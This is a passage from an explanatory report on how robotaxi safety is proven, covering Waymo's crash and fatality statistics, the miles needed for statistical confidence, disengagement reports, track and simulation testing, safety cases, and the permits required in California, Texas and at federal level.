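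Only the crashes in San Francisco and Arizona fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash happened after the end of June, in a city the total does not cover. The federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026 contain one death, the motorcyclist's, according to *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix. The overall count may since have risen to four. On November 16, 2026, a speeding SUV hit two Waymos waiting at a junction in Phoenix, and Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư, đâm văng 2 xe taxi* reported that the SUV's driver was in extremely critical condition.

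At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two, but drivers at the national rate would have two or fewer 43 percent of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The highest death rate that fits Waymo's record at 95 percent confidence is about 2.3 per 100 million miles. This makes it unlikely that the cars are more than about twice as deadly as human drivers, but it does not show that they are less deadly. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not publish a separate figure for them.

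The comparison has to count crashes the same way for Waymo and for human drivers, whether or not it includes crashes that other people caused. Without those crashes, Waymo has no deaths in 271.3 million miles, just short of the 275 million that the formula requires. But the human rate used in the formula also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless. If those made up half of the total, removing them would halve the benchmark and double the required distance to 550 million miles.

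A different correction helps Waymo. The national rate divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, so one death in a two-car crash is counted against the miles of both cars, while Waymo's rate counts it against the miles of the Waymo car alone. Waymo says an average police-recorded crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If fatal crashes do too, the fair benchmark is nearly 2 per 100 million miles, and human drivers would have had about five fatal crashes in Waymo's distance. They would still have had two or fewer about 10 percent of the time, so the evidence would favour Waymo but fall short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

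### Fleet size and calendar time

Google took about six years to drive 1.3 million miles. At that pace, 275 million miles would have taken well over a thousand years. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. The fleet is now far larger, and at 4 million miles a week it would cover the same 275 million miles in 69 weeks. It would still need more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles required to prove a 20 percent improvement.

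Few companies could pay for such a fleet without selling rides, so most of the miles come after the launch. In 2024, nearly four years after Waymo opened its service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs, its researchers published a comparison with human drivers that covered 7.1 million driverless miles. That was half of what the formula requires for serious injuries, even if none had occurred. So Waymo opened in October 2020 without statistical proof from driverless miles that its cars caused fewer deaths or serious injuries. Any testing lag before then went into gathering the other evidence it relied on.

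### New software and new roads

The formula assumes that the risk per mile stays the same throughout the test. This is nearly true of human drivers as a group from one year to the next. But a robotaxi company changes its driver whenever it updates the software, as Jang (2026) emphasises in the actuarial paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Waymo's mid-2023 and mid-2024 software are different risks to an insurer.

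On the strictest view, the mileage count should restart with each software release. A company with Waymo's mileage that released new software every month would drive about 17 million miles on each release. A month without a death would only rule out death rates above about 17 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human average. The company could never prove anything useful about its death rate, however many years it kept driving.

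Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, on the grounds that smaller groups have less statistical power and that researchers do the same for other safety features, such as automatic braking. This is reasonable if most updates make the car safer or leave it about the same, in which case the combined record probably understates how safe the current software is. But Waymo cannot use that record to detect one bad release quickly, because a few million dangerous miles hardly change an average over 271 million. It has to catch a bad release before it reaches the road, or notice an early rise in more common kinds of crash.

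Insurers have a compromise between starting again and combining everything, called credibility weighting. When they estimate the risk in one city, they give that city's own record a weight of

Z = w / (w + K)

and give the rest of the weight to the average of all cities. Here w is the amount of driving in the city, and K is large when cities differ little from one another or when their records are noisy. Jang applied a version of this to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas and got weights between 0.12 and 0.46. Even with hundreds of crashes to go on, then, a city's own record counted for less than half of the estimate. With two deaths in total, it would count for almost nothing.

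The miles required also depend on the city, because the safer its human drivers are, the more miles it takes to prove that a machine is safer. Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so the zero-crash test takes 30 million miles in Phoenix but less than 8 million in San Francisco.

Combined figures can also hide worse results in individual cities. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent above the human rate, though the sample was small.

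Nearly all of Waymo's miles come from city streets in places with little or no snow. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that automated cars are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". A company that expands to freeways or snow needs to start a new count of miles driven in those conditions, and its earlier miles are at best a reason to expect a good result.

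### Many rare causes

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that dangerous surprises on the road may have a "heavy tail", meaning that much of the danger may come from a very large number of different situations, each extremely rare.

Two hypothetical cars each meet a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles. The first has trouble with 10 kinds of situation, each of which comes up once in a million miles. The second has trouble with 10,000 kinds, each of which comes up once in a billion miles. Both drive 10 million miles, and their engineers fix every kind of problem they see. The first car will almost certainly meet all 10 kinds, so fixing them leaves it with hardly any dangerous surprises. The second will meet about 100 of its 10,000 kinds, and fixing them makes it only 1 percent safer.

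The zero-crash formula still holds, because it uses only the total rate of fatal crashes, and a million rare causes add up to a total just as one common cause does. If the second car drives 275 million miles without a death, that is as strong evidence of safety as it would be for the first. But with a heavy tail, a car may still be unsafe after its engineers have fixed everything that went wrong in testing. A good record in one city is also weaker evidence of safety in another, which may have its own rare situations.

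Waymo answers doubts about rare situations by noting that its cars now drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter many of these situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It adds that its crash rate could not be so low if the cars handled them badly. This argument holds for situations that come up once in a million miles, but it is much weaker for those that come up once in a billion, because the fleet has probably never encountered most of them.

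A rare event that affects many cars at once is more worrying. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but a whole fleet may run the same software. Kalra and Paddock mentioned cyberattacks as one way driverless cars could bring new risks. A fault that struck hundreds of cars in the same hour would break the formula's assumption that each mile is independent, and a fleet could have an excellent record until the day most of its deaths occurred. More miles would not help much against this risk, so a company has to address it through its software design and the way it releases updates.

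### Launching before proof

If proof about death rates takes hundreds of millions of miles, and only a commercial fleet can drive that far, a company has to launch before it has the proof or not launch at all. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made a well-known case for launching early. They compared allowing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In their model, according to Waymo's summary, launching early prevented more harm.

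Human drivers cause about 3,300 deaths a year in a tenth of American driving. If driverless cars that were 10 percent safer took over that tenth, they would save about 330 lives a year, so waiting ten years for a better car would mean about 3,300 more deaths. Waiting might not bring the better car any sooner, since engineers learn from the miles that the early cars drive.

Even if all of this is right, early crashes may turn the public against the technology. In the same example, cars that were 90 percent safer would save about 2,900 lives a year. If anger over an early launch delayed those cars by little more than a year, the delay would cost as many lives as the early launch had saved in the ten years before. So the case for an early launch depends on how the public and regulators react to the first deaths, which is much harder to predict than the number of lives saved per mile.

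It is also hard for a company to know whether its cars are slightly safer than human drivers, as Kalra and Groves's argument assumes. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles to prove that a car's death rate is 10 percent below the human one. A company that claims its cars are already slightly safer is relying on its own judgment, and the people who share the road with those cars may not have agreed to that. "We didn't even know when the robotaxis were coming," Marni Von Wilpert, a San Diego councilwoman, told the Los Angeles Times.

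Starting small answers much of this objection. Suppose a company unknowingly deploys cars that are ten times as dangerous as human drivers in every respect. In their first million driverless miles, the cars would be expected to kill 0.1 people, but they would also have about 16 crashes that set off an airbag, compared with one or two for human drivers. The company and its regulator would almost certainly discover the problem before anyone died. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended pilot studies, with liability shared between companies, insurers, government and consumers, and rules that change as the evidence comes in.

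Starting with a small fleet is much less useful for catching a car that is only 10 or 20 percent worse than a human driver, or one whose worst faults appear once in a hundred million miles. Those problems show up only as the fleet grows, if at all. Even so, starting small and expanding in steps seems better than waiting for proof or opening everywhere at once, provided that someone outside the company can see the crash reports and has the power to stop the expansion.

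## Tests before launch: simulation, test tracks and supervised driving

When Waymo opened its Phoenix service in October 2020, it published its safety record there. Its cars had driven 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them by September 2020. They had made contact with another vehicle, a person or an object 18 times. Waymo also counted 29 cases in which a safety driver had prevented a collision that, according to simulations, would otherwise have happened.

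Demonstrating a low fatality rate would take 275 million miles of driving without a death, so Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles could prove almost nothing about the risk of fatal crashes. Waymo had to support its safety claims with supervised driving, staged tests on closed tracks, reconstructions of past crashes and simulated traffic. Other developers use the same methods.

### Supervised driving and disengagements

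A safety driver is there to prevent crashes, so the crash record of a supervised car shows little about how the car would drive without one. Engineers learn more from the moments when the driver takes over. They can replay the recording in a simulator and let the software keep driving to see whether the takeover was necessary.

For more than a decade, California required each company that tested on the state's roads to publicly report some of these handovers, called disengagements, once a year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reproduces the legal definition, which covers handovers after the technology fails and those in which the car's safe operation requires the driver to take control at once.

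The second part of the definition leaves a lot to the company's judgment. Google wrote in its first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, that its safety drivers took over many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 272 failures of the technology and only 69 takeovers for safety. In Google's simulations, 13 of those 69 would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. Another company with an identical car could have looked far worse if it had reported every takeover by an uneasy driver.

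The choice of streets also affects the figures. A car needs less help in an empty office park at night than in central San Francisco at rush hour. Companies that want to learn quickly send their cars where the software still fails, which makes their figures worse. A company that wanted good figures could stick to easy streets. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, but that would make the tests more dangerous.

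The reports also left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They excluded cars in commercial service too, so a company's figures omitted its most proven cars. The DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

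Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that the delivery and robotaxi developer Nuro had averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before, and called this not "exactly a vote of confidence". Nobody can tell from the rate alone whether Nuro's software got worse, the company moved to harder streets, or it told its drivers to be more careful.

Researchers have misused the figures too. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), compared one disengagement per 50,000 miles for the best automated cars with about one crash per 530,000 miles for human drivers. They took this as a sign that the cars were much less safe, but noted that critics consider the disengagement rate biased. Most takeovers do not prevent a crash, so the comparison is very weak evidence of how safe the cars are.

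California abolished the reports in April 2026. Companies had asked for a measure that excluded routine handovers, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. They now report system failures, cars that get stuck in traffic and, during tests, hard braking. A hard stop counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. Sudden stops matter because 58 percent of the automated-car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, according to the California State Assembly. A sensor can record a hard stop without anyone deciding whether it was necessary, so the new figures should be harder to manipulate, though they will still depend on where each company drives.

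### Closed tracks

On a closed track, staff can stage a dangerous situation, such as a car cutting in sharply or a person stepping out from behind a parked van, and repeat it as often as they like. Waymo has staged thousands of such scenes on a former air base in California.

If a car passes the same test 300 times in a row, the tester can use the zero-crash formula to say with 95 percent confidence that the car fails less than 1 percent of the time. If cars on the road meet that situation once every 100,000 miles, it should cause a failure less than once every 10 million miles. Meeting the situation 300 times in ordinary driving would take about 30 million miles, while a track crew could run the 300 tests in a few weeks.

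The saving depends on a good estimate of how often the situation comes up, and on runs that resemble real conditions. For example, a child may run out in heavy rain, towards a low sun or behind a dog. Testers also have to think of the situation beforehand. When they do, tracks have an advantage over any simulator because the brakes, tyres and sensors are real.

### Putting the software into old crashes

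Developers can take dangerous test situations from crash records instead of inventing them. In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a study of 72 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's cars were driving. They rebuilt each crash in a simulator from the official records, then put Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers.

When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many fatal crashes start with someone who is drunk, speeding or running a red light, and software that obeys the law does none of these things. Avoiding a crash that someone else starts is harder. When the software replaced the driver who had not started the crash, it avoided 82 percent of the crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. In most of the remaining 8 percent, another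 vehicle hit the car from behind.

The sample included only crashes that had happened, so the human drivers in it had avoided none of them. Even a mediocre driver put in the same situations would avoid some of the crashes. So in 2022, Waymo's researchers compared the software with a model of a driver who is never drunk or tired and always watches the danger. They called the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict".

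| Response to a crash that someone else starts | Crashes prevented | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON model of an attentive human | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

NIEON is a demanding standard, since no real person is always attentive. But the earlier study put the software in the responding role fewer than 40 times, so the difference between 62.5 and 75 percent is at most four crashes. The result also depends on the simulator's assumptions about what the other driver would have done if the first driver had reacted differently.

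A more basic limit is that old crashes involve only human mistakes. A car that avoids all of those crashes might still brake for a shadow or lose track of where it is, and police records from 2008 don't include those errors.

### Making rare events common

By 2020, Waymo had driven about 15 billion miles in simulation, more than 50 times the distance the formula requires. These miles didn't prove its cars safe before the service opened, because simulated miles are not as good as real ones. A simulator reproduces traffic only as well as its designers understand it, and nothing dangerous happens in most of the simulated miles.

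*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) shows why uneventful driving is a problem for software that learns from examples. At each training step, the software adjusts itself using a batch of data. Safe moments add almost no useful information to that adjustment, but they do add random noise. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that if one moment in 10ʳ is dangerous, the variance of the training signal is at least 10ʳ times as large as it would be without the safe moments. If one moment in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large. Dangerous moments become rarer as the car gets safer, so each improvement makes the next one harder to learn.

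To improve testing, Feng, Liu and their colleagues at the University of Michigan had already trained the simulated traffic around a car to create dangerous situations more often than real traffic does. They then corrected for the difference in frequency.

The researchers used recordings of ordinary drivers to model how likely each manoeuvre is in each situation. Every tenth of a second, a simulated vehicle could change lanes to the left or right or choose one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking. A measure of danger identified moments when a crash could soon follow. At those moments, a neural network raised the chance that a nearby vehicle would do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, the traffic behaved normally.

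The network had to learn which manoeuvre to make more likely, and when, so the curse of rarity applied to it too. Feng and colleagues trained it only on the dangerous moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3 percent of the data. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all of the data made no progress.

The correction uses a standard technique called importance sampling:

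crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, and cᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that test's events in normal traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the exaggerated traffic. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously at a certain point once in 10,000 passes, and simulated drivers do it once in 10. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 tests produce 100 cut-ins and five crashes, the estimated rate is five crashes per million passes. In normal traffic, it would take about 200,000 passes to see one crash.

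Feng and colleagues checked the method by running 234 million simulated tests in normal traffic and about 3 million in exaggerated traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the exaggerated traffic, but the two crash rates agreed after the correction. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in exaggerated traffic | Speed-up |
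|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the last two rows, the team drove a real Lincoln around closed tracks among virtual cars, so it could "crash" without damage, Liu told Mcity, the university's test centre. Nobody drove the 21 or 25 million ordinary tests, so those speed-ups are calculated.

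The claimed acceleration of 1,000 to 100,000 times is therefore believable, but it applies to the time spent counting crashes, and the accuracy of the result depends on the model of normal traffic. Making rare events more frequent cannot produce an event that nobody has recorded and to which the model assigns zero probability. The model covered only other vehicles and the shape of the road, not weather or roadworks. Liu and Feng warn that an inaccurate simulation can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

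The same group has since built a broader simulator with pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) used it to test Autoware, a free driving system that many researchers use. They gave its planning software perfect information about the surrounding traffic and the traffic lights, so it could not fail by overlooking something. In about 6,000 runs, it still crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

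In another run, with simulated sensors, a car cut in and Autoware braked to a complete stop. Because it then pulled away more slowly than a human driver would have, the car behind ran into it.

Autoware's result is not evidence about Waymo's software, which is a different product. It is also an easy case for a simulator, because a safety driver would notice within days that a car crashes every 240 miles. A more convincing test would be to predict the crash rate of a fleet about as safe as human drivers and compare the prediction with the fleet's actual crash rate on the road.

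### One fault from discovery to repair

In October 2021, a driverless test car belonging to Pony.ai, a Chinese-American developer, ran into a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. Its driving software had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to a rounding error, according to the California State Assembly.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so two calculations of the same position can differ slightly. A diagnostic function in Pony.ai's software compared such values to check the car's estimate of its location. In a rare combination of circumstances, it misclassified a harmless difference as an error and shut down the driving software.

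An engineer with such a fault would first replay the recording in the simulator until the shutdown happens again. She would then vary the speed, the position and the size of the rounding error to see whether similar conditions also cause a shutdown. The obvious repair is to make the check more tolerant, but a check that is too tolerant could fail to detect when the car really is lost, so she also has to test the new version against real position errors.

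The company then has to test the repaired software on its whole library of old scenarios, because a change in one place can break something elsewhere. A cautious company then tries it with safety drivers or on part of the fleet before updating every car. Pony.ai corrected its code immediately, and the federal regulator accepted the repair for the three cars affected. The California DMV, which had withdrawn the company's permit, had let Pony.ai drive again by late 2022, but only with a safety driver.

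The repair was quick, but getting permission to test again took about a year. That year looks like testing lag, though part of it may have gone into convincing the DMV that the company had no similar faults. Exaggerated traffic would probably never have exposed this fault, since other cars played no part in it. Crash reconstructions would have missed it too. Supervised driving might have caught it, with enough miles.

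### Safety cases

After all these tests, a company still has to decide whether the combined results are good enough. It explains its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that the car can carry passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Narrower claims support it, for example that the car will stop for a child who runs into the road. Each of these needs evidence, such as the 300 track runs. A reader who distrusts the track runs can see which claims depend on them.

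UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, lists what a safety case for a driverless product should cover, from sensor faults to maintenance. It sets no minimum number of miles or maximum crash rate, so each company chooses its own limits and has to defend them.

Waymo published its approach to safety in October 2020 and a fuller account in 2023. The company aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk" in its hardware, driving behaviour and fleet operations. It has to approve each new software release before launch, and in 2025 its researchers added guidelines for doing so, with twelve criteria that include avoiding collisions and obeying traffic law.

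The obvious objection to a safety case is that the company writes it, runs the tests, sets the pass mark and loses money if it fails. Safety cases have gone wrong in this way before. In 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

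UL 4600 requires an independent assessment to help prevent this, but the assessor may work for the same company. Outsiders have trouble checking the result. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a review of 110 studies of how to find or generate rare scenarios, notes that the leading companies keep much of their method secret for competitive reasons, which can make the public distrust it. Waymo said in late 2025 that outside auditors had reviewed its safety case programme. That is an improvement, though reviewing how a company builds its case is easier than checking every claim in it.

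Waymo calls its crash statistics a "retrospective validation", and relies on its safety case to decide whether a car is ready. Its low rate of serious crashes suggests that it has judged well so far, but this is not evidence that a less careful company with an equally long safety case would judge well too. California's new rules require companies to prepare a safety case, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This will help if the department has engineers who can find flaws in a safety case.

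### Preparing for a new city

Google sent its first cars to the Phoenix area in April 2016, with people driving them to map the streets. The public could hail a driverless car there in October 2020, four and a half years later. In Denver, Waymo began with human drivers in September 2025 and took its first public riders about a year later, in September 2026.

Preparation was more than four times as fast in Denver as in Phoenix, where Waymo was still building its system. In Denver, Waymo had to check a working system on new streets and in different weather, and set up depots and chargers. The year in Denver is therefore closer to the time testing alone takes than the four and a half years in Phoenix, though it is probably still an overestimate.

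Researchers hope to cut the local work further. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) started with software that had learned to drive by imitating people in Boston. In a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, it reached its goal only 42 percent of the time. They then had copies of the software practise among one another in a simulator built from Singapore's map. Each copy gained points for reaching its goal and lost points for crashing, leaving the road or straying too far from the human habits it had learned in Boston.

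The success rate rose to about 90 percent without any training on recordings of Singapore drivers. Software trained to imitate drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenes reached only 55 percent. Most of the gain came from a drop in failures that involved leaving the road, from 36 to 0.9 percent.

A map may therefore replace much of the local driving data, but mainly for development. The trained software still collided in 0.7 percent of the nine-second scenes, or roughly once every 20 minutes. The simulation also left out object recognition. Wang, whose research Waymo funds, and his colleagues do not claim that the software is ready for the road.

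Total test mileage shows no such decline. Companies drove 9.1 million test miles in California in the year to November 2023, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The total fell to 4.5 million the following year, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), then rose back above 9 million the year after. The drop came just after Cruise lost its driverless permits, so these totals depend more on which companies are testing than on how much testing a car needs.

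Testing time is falling for companies that take a proven system to another city, but there is little sign that it is falling for a company's first driverless launch. Zoox, which opened in Las Vegas in 2025, still drove 1.2 million test miles in California that year, according to Consumer Watchdog.

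## Permits and approvals, place by place

Waymo needed very little permission to open in Phoenix in October 2020. Arizona's governor had invited companies to test self-driving cars in 2015. In 2018, he ordered companies with driverless cars to declare in writing that the cars would obey traffic law and could stop safely after a failure. To carry paying passengers, Waymo also needed the same kind of licence as Uber. The state granted Waymo's in January 2018, less than two weeks after the company applied.

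Waiting for permits therefore accounts for almost none of the fifteen years between the desert race and the first public service. It may account for more of the delay elsewhere. States and countries have set very different rules for very similar cars, so comparing their launch dates shows roughly how long the rules delayed service.

### California's two agencies

California legislated early, passing Senate Bill 1298 in 2012. The law required the DMV to write rules by January 2015 for automated cars "with or without the presence of a driver inside the vehicle", according to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017). Rules for tests with a safety driver took effect in September 2014, but the driverless rules came more than three years late. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones* lists a first draft of the driverless rules in December 2015, a second in September 2016,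 a formal proposal in March 2017 and two more revisions that autumn.

A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses chauffeured cars. The DMV decides whether the cars are safe enough to drive on public roads. The CPUC reviews the company's passenger safety plan, including how riders find the right car, how they reach staff during a trip and what the company does about a hostile person outside the car, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

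| Date | Step | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | DMV testing rules | Tests with a safety driver |
| April 2, 2018 | DMV driverless rules | Driverless tests and public use, with separate permits |
| May 2018 | CPUC pilot programmes | Free rides for passengers |
| October 2018 | Waymo's driverless test permit | Driverless tests in and around Mountain View |
| November 2020 | CPUC deployment decision | Applications to charge fares |
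| September 30, 2021 | DMV deployment permits for Cruise and Waymo | Commercial service, if the CPUC agreed |
| February 28, 2022 | CPUC permits for both companies | Fares with a safety driver in the car |
| August 10, 2023 | CPUC vote | Driverless fares at any hour in San Francisco |
| April 28, 2026 | New DMV rules | Heavy trucks, with more evidence required of every company |

The permits issued in 2021 depended heavily on the companies' own assurances. California DMV (2021) required a company to describe its operating domain, carry $5 million in insurance and certify that it had tested the cars and considered them safe. The DMV also had to be satisfied that the cars posed no unreasonable risk, but the listed requirements included no maximum crash rate.

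The CPUC did not have a statistical case either when it voted in August 2023. Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted in favour, said that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers (CPUC (2023)).

Under the stricter rules of April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to launch, according to the California DMV. It must also submit its safety case, which the department may show to outside experts (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Since July, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

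Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish one of the 50,000-mile stages in under two months. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two hours. By the zero-crash formula, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that a car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles or so, which would be a terrible record for a human driver. The requirement may stop a company with a half-finished car, but the DMV has to do most of the checking when it reads the safety case.

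### Phoenix and San Francisco

The CPUC voted in August 2023, 34 months after Waymo opened in Phoenix. Permits can't have delayed Waymo in San Francisco by more than those 34 months, unless it would otherwise have opened there before Phoenix. That is unlikely, because San Francisco's streets are steeper and more crowded than those of the Phoenix suburbs.

The approval process probably delayed Waymo by much less than 34 months. Waymo did not start driverless trips in San Francisco, with its own employees as passengers, until March 2022. It applied to charge for driverless rides on December 12, 2022, when 26 of the 34 months had passed. While the CPUC considered the application, Waymo could give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. The company lost fares during those last eight months, but its engineers could keep learning from the cars' driving.

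The DMV's earlier review had also taken about eight months. Waymo applied in January 2021, according to Engadget's *Waymo and Cruise get DMV approval to offer autonomous rides in California*, and got its permit at the end of September. But that permit still required a driver, and Waymo was not yet running driverless cars in the city.

The rules may also account for some of the 26 months before the final application. The CPUC did not decide how companies could charge for driverless rides until November 2020, so even a company with a finished car could not have sold one in San Francisco when the Phoenix service opened. A company that expects a long wait may put off preparing for a city. A fair guess is that permits delayed Waymo's paid service in San Francisco by 8 to 16 months, with the lower figure more likely.

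The order in which Waymo opened other cities supports a low estimate.

| City | State approval of driverless cars before launch | Waymo's public driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | None beyond a written declaration | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | DMV and CPUC | Paid from August 2023, with no waiting list from June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | DMV and CPUC | Paid from spring 2024, with no waiting list from November 2024 |
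| Austin | None | March 2025 |
| Atlanta | None | June 2025 |

Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, and the same law barred its cities from making their own rules. Yet Austin got Waymo's service after both of the big Californian cities. Cruise also charged for driverless rides in San Francisco, at night and in part of the city, before it started in Phoenix and Austin in December 2022. If permits had been the main obstacle, both companies should have gone to Texas first. They evidently thought that San Francisco, where they had their engineers and plenty of likely customers, was worth the paperwork. (Texas has since become a little stricter. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service.)

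Most companies testing in California were probably not waiting for permission to remove the driver, because their cars still needed one. When the state's driverless rules took effect in April 2018, 50 manufacturers had permits to test with a safety driver (PropertyCasualty360, *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2018). Six months later, only Waymo had a permit to test without one (Stumpf, *Waymo Issued California's First Permit to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads*, 2018). Cruise got its driverless permit two years after that.

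Strict rules also lead companies to do their early driverless tests elsewhere, an effect the comparison misses. Steve Mahan took his 2015 ride in Austin, and Waymo began regular driverless tests near Phoenix in late 2017, when California still required a person at the wheel. If California had written its rules on time, Waymo might have started those tests near its headquarters, but this probably would not have brought the first public service forward by more than a few months.

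### Later expansions in California

An operator in California has to go back to both agencies to cover new areas. CPUC staff took six weeks to approve Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles in 2024 and eight weeks for San José in 2025. The approval for San Diego and other areas took 28 weeks, from January 28 to August 14, 2026.

The opponents mostly raised matters that the staff had no power to decide. San Diego's transit agency feared that stalled cars would block its trolleys and that taxi drivers would lose work. It was also concerned that cities had no say. The CPUC answered that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that the other concerns belonged in a general review of the CPUC's rules. It gave Los Angeles a similar answer in 2024, when the city's transport department asked for a hearing, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.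 In May 2026, the staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of the cars and looked after riders during a major disruption.

Even this long review seems to have delayed Waymo's service in San Diego only slightly. The DMV approved the area in November 2025, and Waymo said then that it would take its first riders there in mid-2026 (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025)). Waymo announced its first San Diego riders on September 1, eighteen days after the CPUC's approval. It announced its first riders in Tampa at the same time, although Florida requires no such permit.

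### Self-certification

The US government doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and each manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet them, which is called self-certification. NHTSA can later investigate defects and order a recall. In Europe, a public authority has to approve each model of car before it goes on sale.

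The American standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, mirrors and airbags, but not the driver's skill, because states license drivers. A robotaxi's driver is software built into the car, and no federal standard yet tests how well it drives. Waymo's cars keep their steering wheels and pedals, so they could operate under the ordinary vehicle standards without an exemption, as New Atlas' *Purpose-built robotaxis get official nod for paid operation in the US* explains.

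A vehicle designed without manual controls may not meet every standard, since some standards assume that a human will use such controls. According to Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, no standard requires a steering wheel, but some refer to one indirectly (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). The maker can apply for a temporary exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. To get one, the maker has to show, among other things, that the vehicle is as safe as one that complies.

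### Three applications for exemption

In late 2018, Nuro asked NHTSA to let it leave the mirrors and standard windscreen off a small delivery vehicle. NHTSA agreed in February 2020, a little over a year later. This was an easy case because the vehicle had no occupants to protect and could go no faster than 25 mph.

Cruise and General Motors sought a harder approval in February 2022, when they applied to NHTSA for the Origin, a passenger shuttle without a steering wheel or brake pedal (Insurance Journal's *California Allows Cruise, Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2022)). NHTSA had still not decided when General Motors abandoned the Origin in July 2024. For the first twenty months or so, the delay looks purely regulatory. Cruise then suspended its driverless cars after a serious crash, and from then on a quick approval would probably not have saved the Origin.

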